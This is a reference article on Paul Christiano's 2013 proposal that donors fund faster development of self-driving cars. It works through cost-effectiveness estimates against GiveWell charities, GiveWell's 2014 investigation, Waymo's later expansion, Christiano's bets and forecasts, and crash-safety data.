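# Paul Christiano's "Self-driving cars as a target for philanthropy"

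## What did Christiano argue, and what is an earlier arrival worth?

In February 2013 Paul Christiano, then a computer science graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that charitable donors pay to make self-driving cars arrive sooner. His post, *Self-driving cars as a target for philanthropy*, appeared on the blog Rational Altruist.

Nobody could buy a self-driving car at the time, though the technology had advanced quickly. In 2004 DARPA, the US military's research agency, set robot cars a 150-mile course, and the best managed about seven miles. A year later five cars finished. By April 2013 Google's test cars had driven more than 435,000 miles on public roads in California (Fagnant and Kockelman 2013, *Preparing a Nation for Autonomous Vehicles*). Each car's rooftop laser scanner cost $70,000. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin had predicted in September 2012 that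 Americans could experience the cars within five years, and Nissan and Volvo were aiming for 2020.

Christiano came to the subject from outside the car industry. His academic interests were algorithms and quantum computing, according to Stafforini, in *Paul Christiano on cause prioritization*, an interview from his graduate years. He had a mathematics degree from MIT and was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI. He also advised 80,000 Hours, an organisation that helps people choose careers that do good. (He is now better known for work on aligning AI systems with human interests, which he took up at OpenAI after his doctorate, as Filan (2021) relates.)

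The blog belonged to the early literature of effective altruism, a movement of people who try to do as much good as they can with their money and time. Its members compare causes, the broad problems or fields a donor can fund, by how much good each dollar does. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, a well-known example, lists four health programmes and estimates what it costs each one to save a life. Christiano wanted to compare a wider range of options. He told Stafforini that he was not very interested in scaling up successful global health programmes, because he expected research to turn up much better options. He said it would not surprise him if his best guess at a charity ten years on were several times more effective than his current one. Faster technology was one candidate. In a later post on Rational Altruist, he wrote that contributing to technological progress may be among the most efficient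 ways to make the world richer, but added that he did not yet know much quantitative support for the idea.

### The argument of the post

The account of the argument here rests on a published abstract, which an AI system wrote for the post's entry in an online bibliography.

Christiano argued that self-driving cars could reduce accidents, lower costs and let people make better use of their time. He also claimed that carmakers and markets have little incentive to hasten the cars beyond what market demand calls for. The usual economic reasoning for such a claim is that buyers will pay for an easier commute and a smaller insurance bill, but not for the minutes that smoother traffic saves the drivers behind them or for the safety of the cyclist in the next lane. The total benefit to society is then larger than the revenue that guides the carmaker's spending, so the carmaker spends less on hastening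 the technology than would be best for society.

Fagnant and Kockelman's estimates partly support this, and suggest that the gap is widest at the start. When self-driving cars make up a tenth of the fleet, about two thirds of the benefit in their model comes from reduced congestion, which helps all travellers. At nine tenths, reduced congestion accounts for only about a third of the benefit. More than half comes from fewer crashes, a saving that goes largely to the people who own and use the cars.

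Christiano named four levers that a donor could pull:

- **Research money.** A donor can pay for research and development directly.
- **Testing.** A donor can pay for more trials of the cars.
- **Lobbying and legal work.** A donor can press for laws that let the cars onto the road. This was a live matter in 2013. The federal road-safety agency was advising states to permit testing but not yet to license sales to the public, while California had ordered its motor-vehicle department to write licensing rules by 2015. The country had almost no settled law on who pays after a crash.
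- **Publicity.** A donor can pay for advertising and public relations, so that people accept the cars sooner.

Christiano cautioned that it is possible to overestimate the political and market forces that favour private adoption. If companies and legislators are less keen than they seem, there is more for a donor's money to do. But the cars may then also be further off, or their development may stall altogether, and money spent on hurrying them may achieve very little. He still concluded that the cause was cost-effective, because the social value was high and the cost of intervening relatively modest.

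That kind of conclusion depends on how much an earlier arrival is worth and how much earlier a given sum can make it. GiveWell looked into the cause in 2014 and doubted that donors could add much to what companies were already doing, but it did not dispute that the benefit would be large.

### How to value a speed-up

If self-driving cars will come anyway and a donor only makes them come sooner, the donor can take credit for the difference between what happens with the donation and what would have happened without it. That difference is temporary, because the two cases look alike once the cars have spread fully in both. A donor who speeds up their arrival by a year therefore can't take credit for the benefits of self-driving cars in all the years that follow.

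Call the time gained the speed-up, and let it be *D* years. Draw the adoption curve, which is the share of driving done by self-driving cars, plotted against time. The yearly benefit climbs along with the curve and levels off at some amount *B*. If the donation slides the whole curve forward by *D* years, then, before any discounting,

gain = *D* × *B*.

This is because the world reaches the first billion dollars of yearly benefit *D* years sooner, and so receives that billion for *D* extra years. The same is true of every further billion up to *B*, so the total gain is *D* times *B*, whatever the shape of the curve. A one-year shift is worth as much for a technology that spreads slowly as for one that spreads fast, although the gain from the slow one arrives later.

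The formula needs the whole curve to move. A push that hastens only the first sales gains much less, and the American estimates show by how much. Fagnant and Kockelman worked out the yearly benefit at three levels of adoption:

| United States, per year | 10% of cars | 50% of cars | 90% of cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 1,100 | 9,600 | 21,700 |
| Crash costs avoided | $5.5 billion | $48.8 billion | $109.7 billion |
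| Congestion (time and fuel) | $16.8 billion | $37.4 billion | $63.0 billion |
| Parking | $3.2 billion | $15.9 billion | $28.7 billion |
| Total economic savings | $25.5 billion | $102.2 billion | $201.4 billion |
| Total with the value of life and of avoided suffering | $37.7 billion | $211.5 billion | $447.1 billion |
| Assumed extra price per car | $10,000 | $5,000 | $3,000 |

If a donor gets the first tenth of the fleet onto the road a year early, and everything after that keeps to its old timetable, the gain is one year of the benefits in the left-hand column, or $25.5 billion and 1,100 lives. Moving the whole curve up to the 90% level by a year would gain $201 billion and 21,700 lives. The early push therefore gains about an eighth of the money and a twentieth of the lives. The share of lives is smaller because the early cars in this model avoid only half of the crashes that a human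 driver would have, while later ones avoid 90%.

Even if the first sales came earlier, mass adoption could still happen when it would have anyway, because it depends on price. In a survey that Fagnant and Kockelman cite, 37% of people said they would definitely or probably choose a self-driving car as their next vehicle, but only 20% did once the question added $3,000 to the price. If the extra cost falls by 8% a year, roughly as it had for electric cars, it takes 15 years to drop from $10,000 to $3,000. If sensors and chips get cheaper through general progress in electronics, early sales do little to change when ordinary families buy. Early sales do bring later ones forward if the parts get cheaper because factories make more of them. Research that makes sensors cheaper probably affects more of the adoption curve than an advertising campaign that wins over the first customers, so Christiano's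 four levers may differ a good deal in value even where each brings the first sales forward by the same number of months.

### A worked example

The arithmetic from here on is this reference's own. It takes the middle column, half of all cars, as the level at which the benefit settles. GiveWell used the same column in its 2014 investigation, now published as Open Philanthropy's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2014), where it rounded the benefit to ten thousand lives and $100 billion a year and noted that it had not vetted the estimates. (Open Philanthropy is the grantmaking organisation that grew out of GiveWell.)

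With *B* at that level, a speed-up of one day is worth a 365th part of it, or about 27 lives and $270 million.

Those gains are well in the future, and a donor could have invested the money in the meantime. A dollar that earns 5% a year grows to $2.65 in twenty years, so a benefit of $270 million twenty years away is worth about $100 million now. Twenty years was a reasonable guess in 2013, given how slowly prices were likely to fall. Fagnant and Kockelman themselves used a rate of 10%, to reflect the uncertainty of a new technology, and at that rate the same benefit is worth only about $40 million.

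Nearly half of the $100 billion is the economic cost of crashes. Most of the rest is time and fuel lost in traffic jams, with a smaller amount for parking. The figure leaves out the statistical value of life and what people would pay to avoid pain, which would double the total to $211.5 billion. A donor who wants to count lives separately should therefore use the smaller total to avoid counting the same deaths twice.

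The $100 billion also excludes the extra cost of the cars. Fagnant and Kockelman assume that self-driving cars cost $5,000 more at this stage and that 63.7 million of them are on the road. Spread over a 15-year vehicle life at their 10% discount rate, this comes to roughly $660 per car per year, or about $42 billion a year for the fleet. Subtracting that would leave a net saving of about $60 billion.

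However, the total understates Christiano's case because it omits one of his three benefits. It counts the hours that people no longer lose to congestion, but not the hours that drivers get back because they need not drive. Fagnant and Kockelman include that freed time only when they work out whether a car is a good buy for its owner, at values from nothing to $10 an hour. By their figures, the average car is on the road for about 350 hours a year. At $5 an hour, the time freed by 63.7 million cars would be worth about $110 billion a year, more than all the listed savings together. Montgomery (2018), in a report for SAFE, a group that campaigns on energy security, valued better use of time in the vehicle at $182 to $219 billion a year. The estimates also leave out the value of new mobility for people who cannot drive and the losses of the 240,000 taxi drivers and 1.6 million truck drivers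 whose jobs the technology could threaten.

All of these estimates date from before any company ran a robotaxi, a driverless car for hire. The safety gains in particular are assumptions. Fagnant and Kockelman started from the fact that human error is the main cause of over 90% of crashes, and assumed that the cars would improve as they became more common.

### What else the money could do

Even if each day gained is worth $100 million, an effective altruist would ask whether the same donation could do more good elsewhere. GiveWell's top charities are a strong alternative. For grants it directed from 2022 to 2024, GiveWell estimates that the average cost of saving a life ranged from $3,500 for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for mosquito nets.

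At a round $5,000 per life, a donor with $100 million could save 20,000 lives. At 10,000 American lives a year, the same sum would have to bring self-driving cars forward by two years to save as many lives in the US alone. The ends of GiveWell's range give a little under two years and a little under three. If the benefit settles at the 90% level rather than at half, eleven months would be enough.

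This comparison slightly favors self-driving cars because it counts every life equally, and malaria kills mostly children under five, who have more years ahead of them than the typical victim of a car crash. But so far it also ignores every benefit of self-driving cars except saving lives.

To count these savings, a donor needs an exchange rate between dollars saved by Americans and dollars given to charity. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives one in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). Each dollar it spends on global health and wellbeing has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. The ratio is so high because money matters far more to the very poor and because cheap health programmes achieve so much. By that standard, saving Americans on middling incomes $100 billion a year is equivalent to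 $100 million of well-spent charity, and one day of those savings, $270 million, is equivalent to $270,000. If the savings go mainly to people who earn more than $50,000, as they might with an expensive new kind of car, they are worth even less.

The table below shows how much $100 million would have to speed up the whole adoption curve to do as much good as it would if given to GiveWell's charities. It applies both yardsticks, $5,000 for a life and a thousand to one for American dollars.

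| What the donor counts | No discounting | Benefit 20 years off, discounted at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| US lives only | 2 years | 5 years 4 months |
| US lives and the $100 billion in savings | 8 months | 21 months |
| The same, plus drivers' freed time at $5 an hour, less the extra price of the cars | 5½ months | 14 months |
| Lives worldwide, and nothing else | 3 weeks | 8 weeks |

The figures in the right-hand column hold even if a death in twenty years is as bad as a death today, which is the reason some people give for not discounting lives. A donor who invests at 5% for twenty years before giving could save 2.65 times as many people, if the cost of saving a life stays the same. Similarly, Christiano told Stafforini that the good done by most charitable work compounds more slowly than money in the market, and that the reasons to hurry in giving were relatively weak.

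The last row changes the result most. *Long-term reasons to favour self-driving cars*, by Cotton-Barratt and Farquhar, quotes a World Health Organization figure of about 1.2 million road deaths worldwide in 2010. The 9,600 lives saved a year in the American estimate are about 30% of US road deaths. The same proportion worldwide would be about 350,000 lives a year, and self-driving cars arriving three weeks earlier would then save as many lives as $100 million given to GiveWell's charities.

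That row is also the least reliable, because it depends on a push in California bringing adoption forward by as many days in Lagos and Dhaka as in Los Angeles, and on the cars preventing the same share of deaths in all three cities. Poorer countries will probably get the cars later, and many of the people who die on their roads are on foot or on motorcycles. Even in their American model, Fagnant and Kockelman assumed only half the safety benefit for pedestrians and cyclists, and a quarter for motorcyclists. If the cars saved only a tenth of the 350,000 lives, the three weeks would become seven months.

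So to do as much good as malaria nets, $100 million spent on self-driving cars would have to bring the whole adoption curve forward by between weeks and a couple of years, depending on whose lives and time the donor counts. If the money sped up only the first tenth of adoption, it would have to bring that tenth forward by eighteen years to save as many American lives as the nets would save children.

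## Can a donor speed up a technology that companies already want to build?

The first company to get self-driving cars onto the road can expect to make a lot of money. It employs the engineers, knows which problems hold the cars back, and can raise capital from investors. If another $100 million of research would speed up the cars enough to pay for itself, the company should want to spend it, and if it doesn't, a rival may. A donor with $100 million therefore seems limited to funding work that companies would have paid for anyway, which changes nothing, or work that they have considered and turned down, probably for good reason.

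Christiano often met this objection, especially when he suggested subsidising start-ups or corporate research and development (R&D). In *Altruism and profit* (July 2013), he summarised the reaction as "But that's a for-profit enterprise, right?" He sympathised with it but did not think the arguments behind it were strong enough. He called it an empirical question, said he was uncertain about the answer, and concluded that it seemed "very unwise to take profitable opportunities off the table".

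Christiano only has to assume that companies sometimes turn down research that would be good for society. They will do so if most of the benefit goes to other people.

### How much innovators keep

In economics, a spillover is the part of a technology's benefit that goes to people other than the company that paid for the research. Rivals copy the idea, and customers get a better product for less than they would have been willing to pay. According to Stiglitz and Wallsten's *Public-Private Technology Partnerships*, knowledge spillovers are the main economic justification for government support of industrial research. The same reasoning applies to support from donors.

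The Yale economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in American business outside farming captured about 2.2% of the total gain from their innovations between 1948 and 2001. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary of his working paper, explains that this figure is so low because an innovator keeps about 7% of the gain in the first year, and that share then shrinks by about 20% a year as patents expire and competitors imitate the product or improve on it. After ten years the innovator's share is below 1%, while society still enjoys the whole gain.

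If self-driving cars were a typical innovation worth $100 billion a year to Americans, their makers would receive about $2 billion a year. But they may not be typical. Drug companies can keep a large share of the value they create because they have strong patents on well-defined products, whereas nobody can charge for most of the value of a better weather forecast. Nordhaus found some evidence that makers of computers and software keep an even smaller share than other firms, because information is easy to copy. The software in a self-driving car is information, but a competitor would still have to build the fleet and get permission to run it.

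Companies may also fail to notice how little they will keep. Cafe Hayek's *What a Bargain!* (2004), a post on an economics blog, reports that Nordhaus suggested excessive optimism as one reason innovators work for so little. In an example based on the dot-com boom, he calculated that faster innovation would have added $6 trillion to the value of technology firms if they kept 90% of the gain, which is close to what the stock market added between 1995 and 2000. At his own estimate of what firms keep, the figure was $400 billion. Investors who make this mistake pay for research that their true share of the benefit would not justify, and so leave less for a donor to do.

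### GiveWell's investigation

GiveWell looked into self-driving cars in 2014 to see whether companies were leaving anything important undone. This was a "shallow investigation", a brief look that helps GiveWell decide where to research further. GiveWell reviewed several reports and published notes from its two interviews, with Daniel Fagnant, co-author of the American benefit estimates (*A conversation with Daniel Fagnant on March 18, 2014*), and Bryant Walker Smith, a fellow at Stanford Law School (*A conversation with Bryant Walker Smith on April 11, 2014*).

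GiveWell concluded that companies had appropriate incentives to do most of the necessary R&D, and that the many bodies moving to regulate self-driving cars seemed to be acting broadly in the public interest. It saw no clear mismatch between the field's importance and its funding, and decided that other causes were more promising. But according to the write-up on the Open Philanthropy site, it had "very limited confidence in that judgment".

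The evidence was mostly about how much work was already under way. Fagnant listed five carmakers that aimed to sell cars with self-driving capabilities by 2020, and said Google was aiming for 2017 or 2018, though with a licensed driver still in the seat. Smith said that universities and corporations generally funded technical research well. This is good evidence that money was plentiful, but weaker evidence that more money would have achieved little. GiveWell left that question open, and the first topic it listed for further research was how additional funding might accelerate development.

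Smith thought the best openings for donors were where large companies had no incentive to act, and he named three:

- Donors could press for rules that let small companies compete. Nevada's motor-vehicle department had set requirements that in effect kept small firms out, on the reasoning that large ones had more to lose and would be more careful. Smith thought this appropriate while safety was so uncertain, but saw that it could shut out smaller innovators.
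- They could build demonstrations of driverless public transport, such as shuttles in a downtown area or an amusement park. Local governments lacked the funds and the political will.
- They could work on rules for unusual vehicles, such as the golf carts that people drive around retirement communities. Regulators had long struggled to classify these, and nobody was campaigning to let them drive themselves.

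These gaps were open partly because less money was at stake. A self-driving golf cart may help someone who can no longer drive, but it does little to hasten the day when half of all cars drive themselves. The first gap is the most likely to affect the whole adoption curve, if a small company turns out to have the better technology.

Christiano and GiveWell could agree on nearly all of these facts. They disagree about whether an extra dollar is still worth giving to a well-funded field, which depends on how quickly the returns to research fall as spending rises.

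### What $100 million buys in a small field and a large one

Research usually yields less per dollar as a field grows. Christiano discussed why in *Contributing to tech progress* (2013), a post about funding companies, academic research and prizes. According to its abstract (also machine-written), one reason is that researchers choose the most attractive problems first. Once a donor's researchers have solved those, the field is less appealing to others who might have joined it.

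For illustration, suppose that the pace of progress varies as yearly spending to the power 0.3. Doubling the spending then speeds up progress by 23%, and doubling the pace takes ten times the money. If a field spends *S* a year and a donor adds a single gift *G*, spent within a year, the speed-up in days is

365 × ((1 + *G*/*S*)^0.3 − 1).

In a field that spends $100 million a year, a gift of $100 million doubles spending for one year. The field makes 1.23 years of progress in that year, so later advances come about 84 days sooner. In a field that spends $10 billion a year, the same gift adds 1% to spending and brings later advances about one day sooner.

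| Field's yearly spending | Speed-up if all $100 million is extra | Speed-up if half of it replaces other spending |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 84 days | 47 days |
| $1 billion | 11 days | 5 days |
| $10 billion | 1 day | half a day |

The exponent is a guess, but the contrast doesn't depend much on it. With an exponent of 0.6, the gift would still gain only two days in the largest field. Spreading the money out helps somewhat in the smallest field, where $10 million a year for ten years gains 106 days.

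To do as much good as GiveWell's charities, a $100 million donation would have to bring self-driving cars forward by about eight months if the donor counts American lives and savings, or three weeks if the donor counts lives worldwide and assumes that the cars spread everywhere at once. A speed-up of 84 days would meet only the worldwide threshold, and a speed-up of one day would fall far short of both.

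The same model shows how Christiano can be right about companies while GiveWell is right about donors. Take a day's speed-up as worth $100 million to Americans, its rough present value if the benefit is twenty years off. An extra 1% of spending for a year gains 1.1 days, worth $110 million. Society therefore comes out ahead on extra research until 1% of spending costs $110 million, which happens when the field spends $11 billion a year. A single company that kept 2.2% of the benefit would stop at about $240 million a year. In between lies an enormous range in which more research would be good for society and bad for the company. (Competition narrows the range, because companies also spend to take the market from one another.)

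But a donor who could buy malaria nets instead needs research to do more good per dollar than the nets, which is a much stricter standard than benefiting society overall. Research meets that standard only while the field spends less than about $45 million a year, if we count American lives and savings without discounting. If we count lives worldwide, the limit is about $500 million. So the field can be underfunded by billions by society's standard and still be a poor choice for an effective altruist.

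Investment in self-driving cars may have been small enough in 2013 to fall within the more generous limit, but it no longer is. Uber alone may put up to $10 billion into self-driving vehicles, according to Axios' *Uber tries a different playbook with robotaxi policy push* (2026), and investors have put billions more into Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project.

These figures hold only if each donated dollar adds a dollar of research. Some of the money will instead replace other research spending. If a company gets a grant for a project it had already budgeted, it can spend its own money on something else, perhaps in another line of business. The right-hand column of the table shows the results if half the gift replaces other spending in this way.

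Crowding out also happens through the labour market. Christiano's abstract describes how funding one area bids up the price of research inputs, which draws researchers from other areas. Engineers who are good at machine vision could otherwise be working on medical scans. If half the extra researchers leave equally valuable work, the net gain halves again, from 47 days to the equivalent of about 24.

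Solving a problem that holds up everything else can be worth far more than an average year of work, so a donor who finds such a bottleneck might do much better than the table suggests. Companies are looking for the same bottlenecks, though, and a donor is most likely to find a neglected one where solving it would help every competitor equally. Attention to a field can also help by raising its prestige and drawing in people who would otherwise have done something less useful.

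### Christiano's four levers

A grant to a carmaker pays for engineers' time, computing and sensors, which carmakers and technology companies already buy in quantity. Uber, for example, has agreed to buy 20,000 electric robotaxis from Lucid over six years and to pay another company, Nuro, for the driving software by the mile (Axios' *Future of Mobility*). A donor who adds to such budgets cannot easily tell which projects would have gone ahead anyway. *Optimal Taxation and R&D Policies* (Akcigit, Hanley and Stantcheva, 2022) analyses a similar problem for governments: each firm knows how productive its own research is but the government does not, so the government cannot fully correct for spillovers. A donor usually knows even less than the government. Published research on a problem that all the companies share is safer to fund, because everyone can use the result. With a prize, the donor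 pays only for success. The rapid progress between DARPA's 2004 and 2005 contests suggests that a prize can also concentrate effort.

Testing also divides into what one company wants and what all of them need. Companies pay for their own test miles, but Smith told GiveWell that it was unclear both how safe the cars had to be and how anyone could demonstrate it. Google's 435,000 miles show the difficulty. Fagnant put the rate for ordinary cars at about one crash per 100,000 miles, so over that distance human drivers would have had four or five crashes and a car twice as safe about two. By chance alone, a car no safer than a human would have two crashes or fewer about one time in five. Ten times as many miles would distinguish the two cases fairly well by total crashes, but deaths are much rarer and take far more driving to measure. A donor might therefore do more by paying for an agreed method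 of proving safety than for another fleet of test cars, which would also create more chances of killing someone while the cars are immature.

Lobbying and legal work can be cheap for what they achieve, since one law can open a whole state to self-driving cars. GiveWell thought donors might be better suited to advocacy than to research, but found the field crowded. Google had successfully lobbied Nevada and California to expressly permit the cars, carmakers were shaping bills in several states, and insurers, plaintiffs' lawyers and consumer groups were starting to get involved. Companies have continued this advocacy. In 2026, Uber published a policy paper on the concerns of cities and workers, and its policy director told Axios that the company would not succeed in places like Chicago, Boston or New York without engaging on the hard issues.

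The returns to a campaign depend on whether the law is holding the cars back. If $1 million bought a one-in-twenty chance of opening a state with 5% of American driving two years early, and the state's whole adoption curve moved with the law, the expected gain would be 1.8 days of the national curve. That is far better than $100 million per day, and not far short of the 2.4 days per $1 million needed to match GiveWell's charities on American lives and savings. If the cars are not ready, changing the law early saves no time. And if the donor funds the campaign that the largest companies want, it may produce rules like Nevada's, which keep smaller competitors out.

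The case for paying for publicity was weakest in 2014. Fagnant saw no significant ideological opposition to the cars, and carmakers had their own reasons to advertise them. Smith thought safety, privacy and liability were bigger obstacles than organised resistance, although he expected that transport workers might organise as the cars became viable. A donor could pay for independent information about safety, which the public may trust more than a manufacturer's advertisements. But overselling the cars can do harm. Smith worried that premature arguments about them could block worthwhile projects such as high-speed rail in California.

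A bad crash could undo the gains from any of the four levers. In interviews, Smith said that deploying the cars quickly might save lives but could also cause a backlash when one crashed, and Fagnant reported that the federal road-safety agency, among others, feared early deaths could delay the whole roll-out. Some people wanted the cars to be twice as safe as the average driver before they went on sale. If a campaign brings the cars forward by a month but adds a 4% chance of a crash that delays them by two years, the expected gain is roughly zero. A donor who wants speed therefore has reason to pay for safety work first, even when that delays the first cars.

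### What Coefficient Giving funds now

Coefficient Giving, the successor to the organisation that turned down self-driving cars, now funds efforts to speed up innovation in general. Its $120 million Abundance and Growth Fund started in March 2025 under the economist Matt Clancy. Coefficient Giving's *Abundance and Growth* page lists areas such as housing reform, innovation policy, energy, clinical trials, government capacity and support for the wider movement that promotes economic progress, but it does not list self-driving cars.

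Most of this work resembles Christiano's third lever, but targets rules and institutions that affect many technologies at once. Faster clinical trials, for example, would help every company testing a drug, so no single company has reason to pay the full cost of reforming them. The fund also pays for some research directly. In May 2025 it gave $1.1 million over two years to Convergent Research, according to a grant record on Longterm Wiki. Convergent Research sets up organisations that each pursue a technical milestone and share the results publicly, which is close to Christiano's idea of removing a bottleneck.

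Caleb Watney has overseen the fund since July 2026. He co-founded the Institute for Progress, a think tank that Coefficient Giving supported early on. *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) praises the institute's record of "counterfactual policy impact", meaning changes that would not have happened without it. Coefficient Giving and the Sloan Foundation have also invited economists to apply for funding to study the returns to R&D (Sloan Foundation's *Call for Letters of Inquiry*).

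## What has the arrival of self-driving cars shown about the case?

In 2014 Google aimed to have self-driving cars ready by 2017 or 2018, and five carmakers were aiming for 2020. In 2020, nobody could buy a car that drove itself without a person ready to take over. The technology instead reached the public as robotaxis, a few cities at a time.

Around 2014 a Google car could take a visitor around Palo Alto without a mistake. But Google's project, now Waymo, only began removing the human safety drivers from its service in 2020, and several rivals never reached that stage. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2021, and Apple and Lyft also gave up theirs.

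Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, lasted longer. Investors once valued it at $30 billion, and in 2023 it had about 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 more in Texas and Arizona. That October, one of its cars hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while pulling over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because officials believed the company had misrepresented what happened. GM stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024.

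Waymo kept expanding its commercial service, from three cities at the start of 2025 to ten markets by March 2026, when it was giving 500,000 paid rides a week, according to Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. By the end of October it was in 15 US cities, according to Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026). Its rivals were far behind. In the spring, Amazon's Zoox was running pilots in parts of two cities, and Tesla's robotaxis operated only in Austin.

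The number of Waymo rides seems to have grown little since March. Sacra, an investment-research firm, still put it at more than 500,000 a week on 4 November, with about 4,000 vehicles, although Waymo's co-chief executive had set a target of a million by the end of the year. State records give a firmer figure for California. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo provided about 357,000 rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier but only 8% above the peak in April.

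Adoption of self-driving cars is still at its very beginning. The American estimates from 2013 imply a national fleet of about 127 million vehicles, so 4,000 robotaxis are about one in 32,000. Waymo reportedly plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Claims Journal's *Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports* (2026)), which would be about one in 6,000. In 2013, it was reasonable to guess that half of all cars would drive themselves in twenty years. With seven of those years left, that guess looks much too short. If the wait turns out to be 35 years, a donor in 2013 who discounted at 5% a year should have valued each day of speed-up at about half of what the twenty-year guess implied.

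### Christiano's bets

In early 2016, Christiano bet at even odds that self-driving ride-hailing would be available in ten US cities by July 2023. He made about a dozen such bets because so many people disagreed with him. He put the probability at 60% that April and below 50% by 2018, and he lost in July 2023. The only service he thought might have met the terms was Waymo's in Phoenix, from 2022.

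In a post that month, Paul Christiano explained that he had been testing the general principle that seven years is a long time and people are too confident when they extrapolate from what a technology cannot do yet. He had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject. Even odds seemed crazy to the three people he spoke to who worked on self-driving cars. Looking back, he would have given 30 to 40%, because expert opinion reflects a lot of knowledge about obstacles that experts find hard to spell out. But he thought 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%, since the technology was close enough by 2023 that the exact date depended on events such as the pandemic, which set ride-hailing back.

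He also disputed the common view that the field had been wildly overoptimistic, since most experts he met had doubted that the cars would be ready by 2023. The targets that companies announced in 2013 and 2014 are evidence for the common view. But they can be consistent with the experts' doubts, because companies have reasons to announce early dates that don't apply to their engineers when someone asks them to bet.

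One of the most important lessons for him was the "big gap between 'pretty good' and 'actually good enough'", which he said he had underestimated as an outsider. Suppose a car makes one mistake every 1,000 miles. A passenger who takes four-mile rides would take about 250 of them before the car made a mistake, and would probably think it was ready. But if one mistake in ten leads to a crash, the car crashes every 10,000 miles, while human drivers crash about once every 100,000. The car would have to become ten times more reliable to match them, and almost no passenger would notice the improvement.

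In a comment under the post, Christiano made a new forecast. His median was 2.5 years, or until about January 2026, before a member of the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest US cities. He had first written two years, but raised the figure within a minute of posting. He warned that he knew nothing beyond public announcements.

Waymo had reached ten metropolitan areas by February 2026, but that did not meet the condition, because the four newest, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando, were open only to invited riders (Waymo, *Ready to Ride*, 2026), and Orlando is not among the 50 largest cities. The table shows when each city opened to everyone. The April date comes from Waymo's *Florida's New Way to Ride* (2026) and a test ride by the local station WKMG (2026). The later dates come from announcements in Waymo's *From the road* (2026), posted on 25 June, 4 August,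 20 August and 14 October.

| City | Open to everyone | Total, any size | Total among the 50 largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles | by the start of 2025 | 3 | 3 |
| Austin, Atlanta (through Uber's app) | 2025 | 5 | 5 |
| Miami, Orlando | 15 April 2026 | 7 | 6 |
| Nashville | 25 June 2026 | 8 | 7 |
| Dallas | 4 August 2026 | 9 | 8 |
| Houston | 20 August 2026 | 10 | 9 |
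| San Antonio, San Diego, Tampa | 14 October 2026 | 13 | 12 |

By this count the condition was met on 14 October 2026, eight or nine months after Christiano's median. The date is fairly robust, because three cities opened at once and any one of them would have brought the total to ten. (If San Jose counts separately from San Francisco, the tenth city was Houston, in August.) Service in two other cities was not yet open to everyone. Prentzel (2026), in *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*, reports that Denver began with selected riders in September, and Las Vegas was still adding riders gradually in late October.

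Christiano's 2023 forecast of an uncertain event was therefore good. The event he had bet on in 2016, self-driving cars in ten US cities of any size, happened on 20 August 2026, three years and a month after the deadline.

### How safe are the cars?

Self-driving cars now have a large record to compare with the safety gains assumed in 2013, though most of the analysis comes from Waymo. In September 2026 Waymo published results for 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, up to the end of June. It compared its crashes, whoever was at fault, with the number it would expect human drivers to have over the same distance.

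It found 841 fewer crashes that caused an injury, a reduction of 82%. Those two figures imply about 185 such crashes, or one every 1.5 million miles, compared with roughly 1,025 for human drivers, or one every 260,000 miles. There were 95% fewer crashes that caused a serious injury or worse. The reduction in injury-causing crashes was 93% for pedestrians, 86% for cyclists and 82% for motorcyclists.

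These results are much better than Fagnant and Kockelman assumed in their model, especially for people outside the car. If Waymo's figures hold up more widely, the first 10% of adoption would save more lives than they estimated. The figures for pedestrians and motorcyclists also strengthen the case in poorer countries, although Waymo has not yet shown that its cars perform as well there. Its plans abroad are for cities in rich countries, such as London, Tokyo, Madrid and Toronto.

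One objection to the comparison is that Waymo chose the method and has a lot to gain from a good result. Its researchers have published earlier versions in a peer-reviewed journal, including one that covered 56.7 million miles, but peer review does not make them independent. Waymo also has to report collisions to California, which counts any contact, however slight. According to Hubbard, it reported 201 in the third quarter of 2026, or 6.0 per million miles, the lowest rate in seven quarters. This supports the claim that the cars have improved, but is little help in comparing them with human drivers, who rarely report minor collisions.

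Waymo also decides where and when its cars drive. It can keep them off difficult streets and take them off the road during floods, while human drivers still have to get home. Waymo says it compares its cars with human drivers "in the same conditions", as its June post on Nashville put it. This answers part of the objection, as long as the benchmark matches the streets and hours that the cars drive. But the results still apply to five cities with mild winters, and mostly to ordinary streets, so they can't show how the cars would do on an icy road in Minnesota.

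Empty cars also make Waymo's safety record harder to compare with that of human drivers. In California, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in the third quarter had no rider on board. A crash is less likely to injure someone if one of the cars is empty, and an empty mile takes nobody where they want to go. If the same share applied to the whole record, Waymo would have had about 65% fewer injury-causing crashes per mile with a passenger than human drivers have per mile, and about 90% fewer serious ones, which is still a large improvement. Empty miles cast less doubt on the figure for pedestrians, because an empty car hurts a pedestrian just as badly as an occupied one.

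Empty cars add to traffic, so the empty miles count more heavily against the 2013 estimates of early gains from reduced congestion.

Deaths remain the hardest outcome to measure. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have been involved in only about three deaths over 270 million miles, too few to measure a reduction directly. A large reduction in serious injuries does make a large reduction in deaths likely.

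### What held the cars back?

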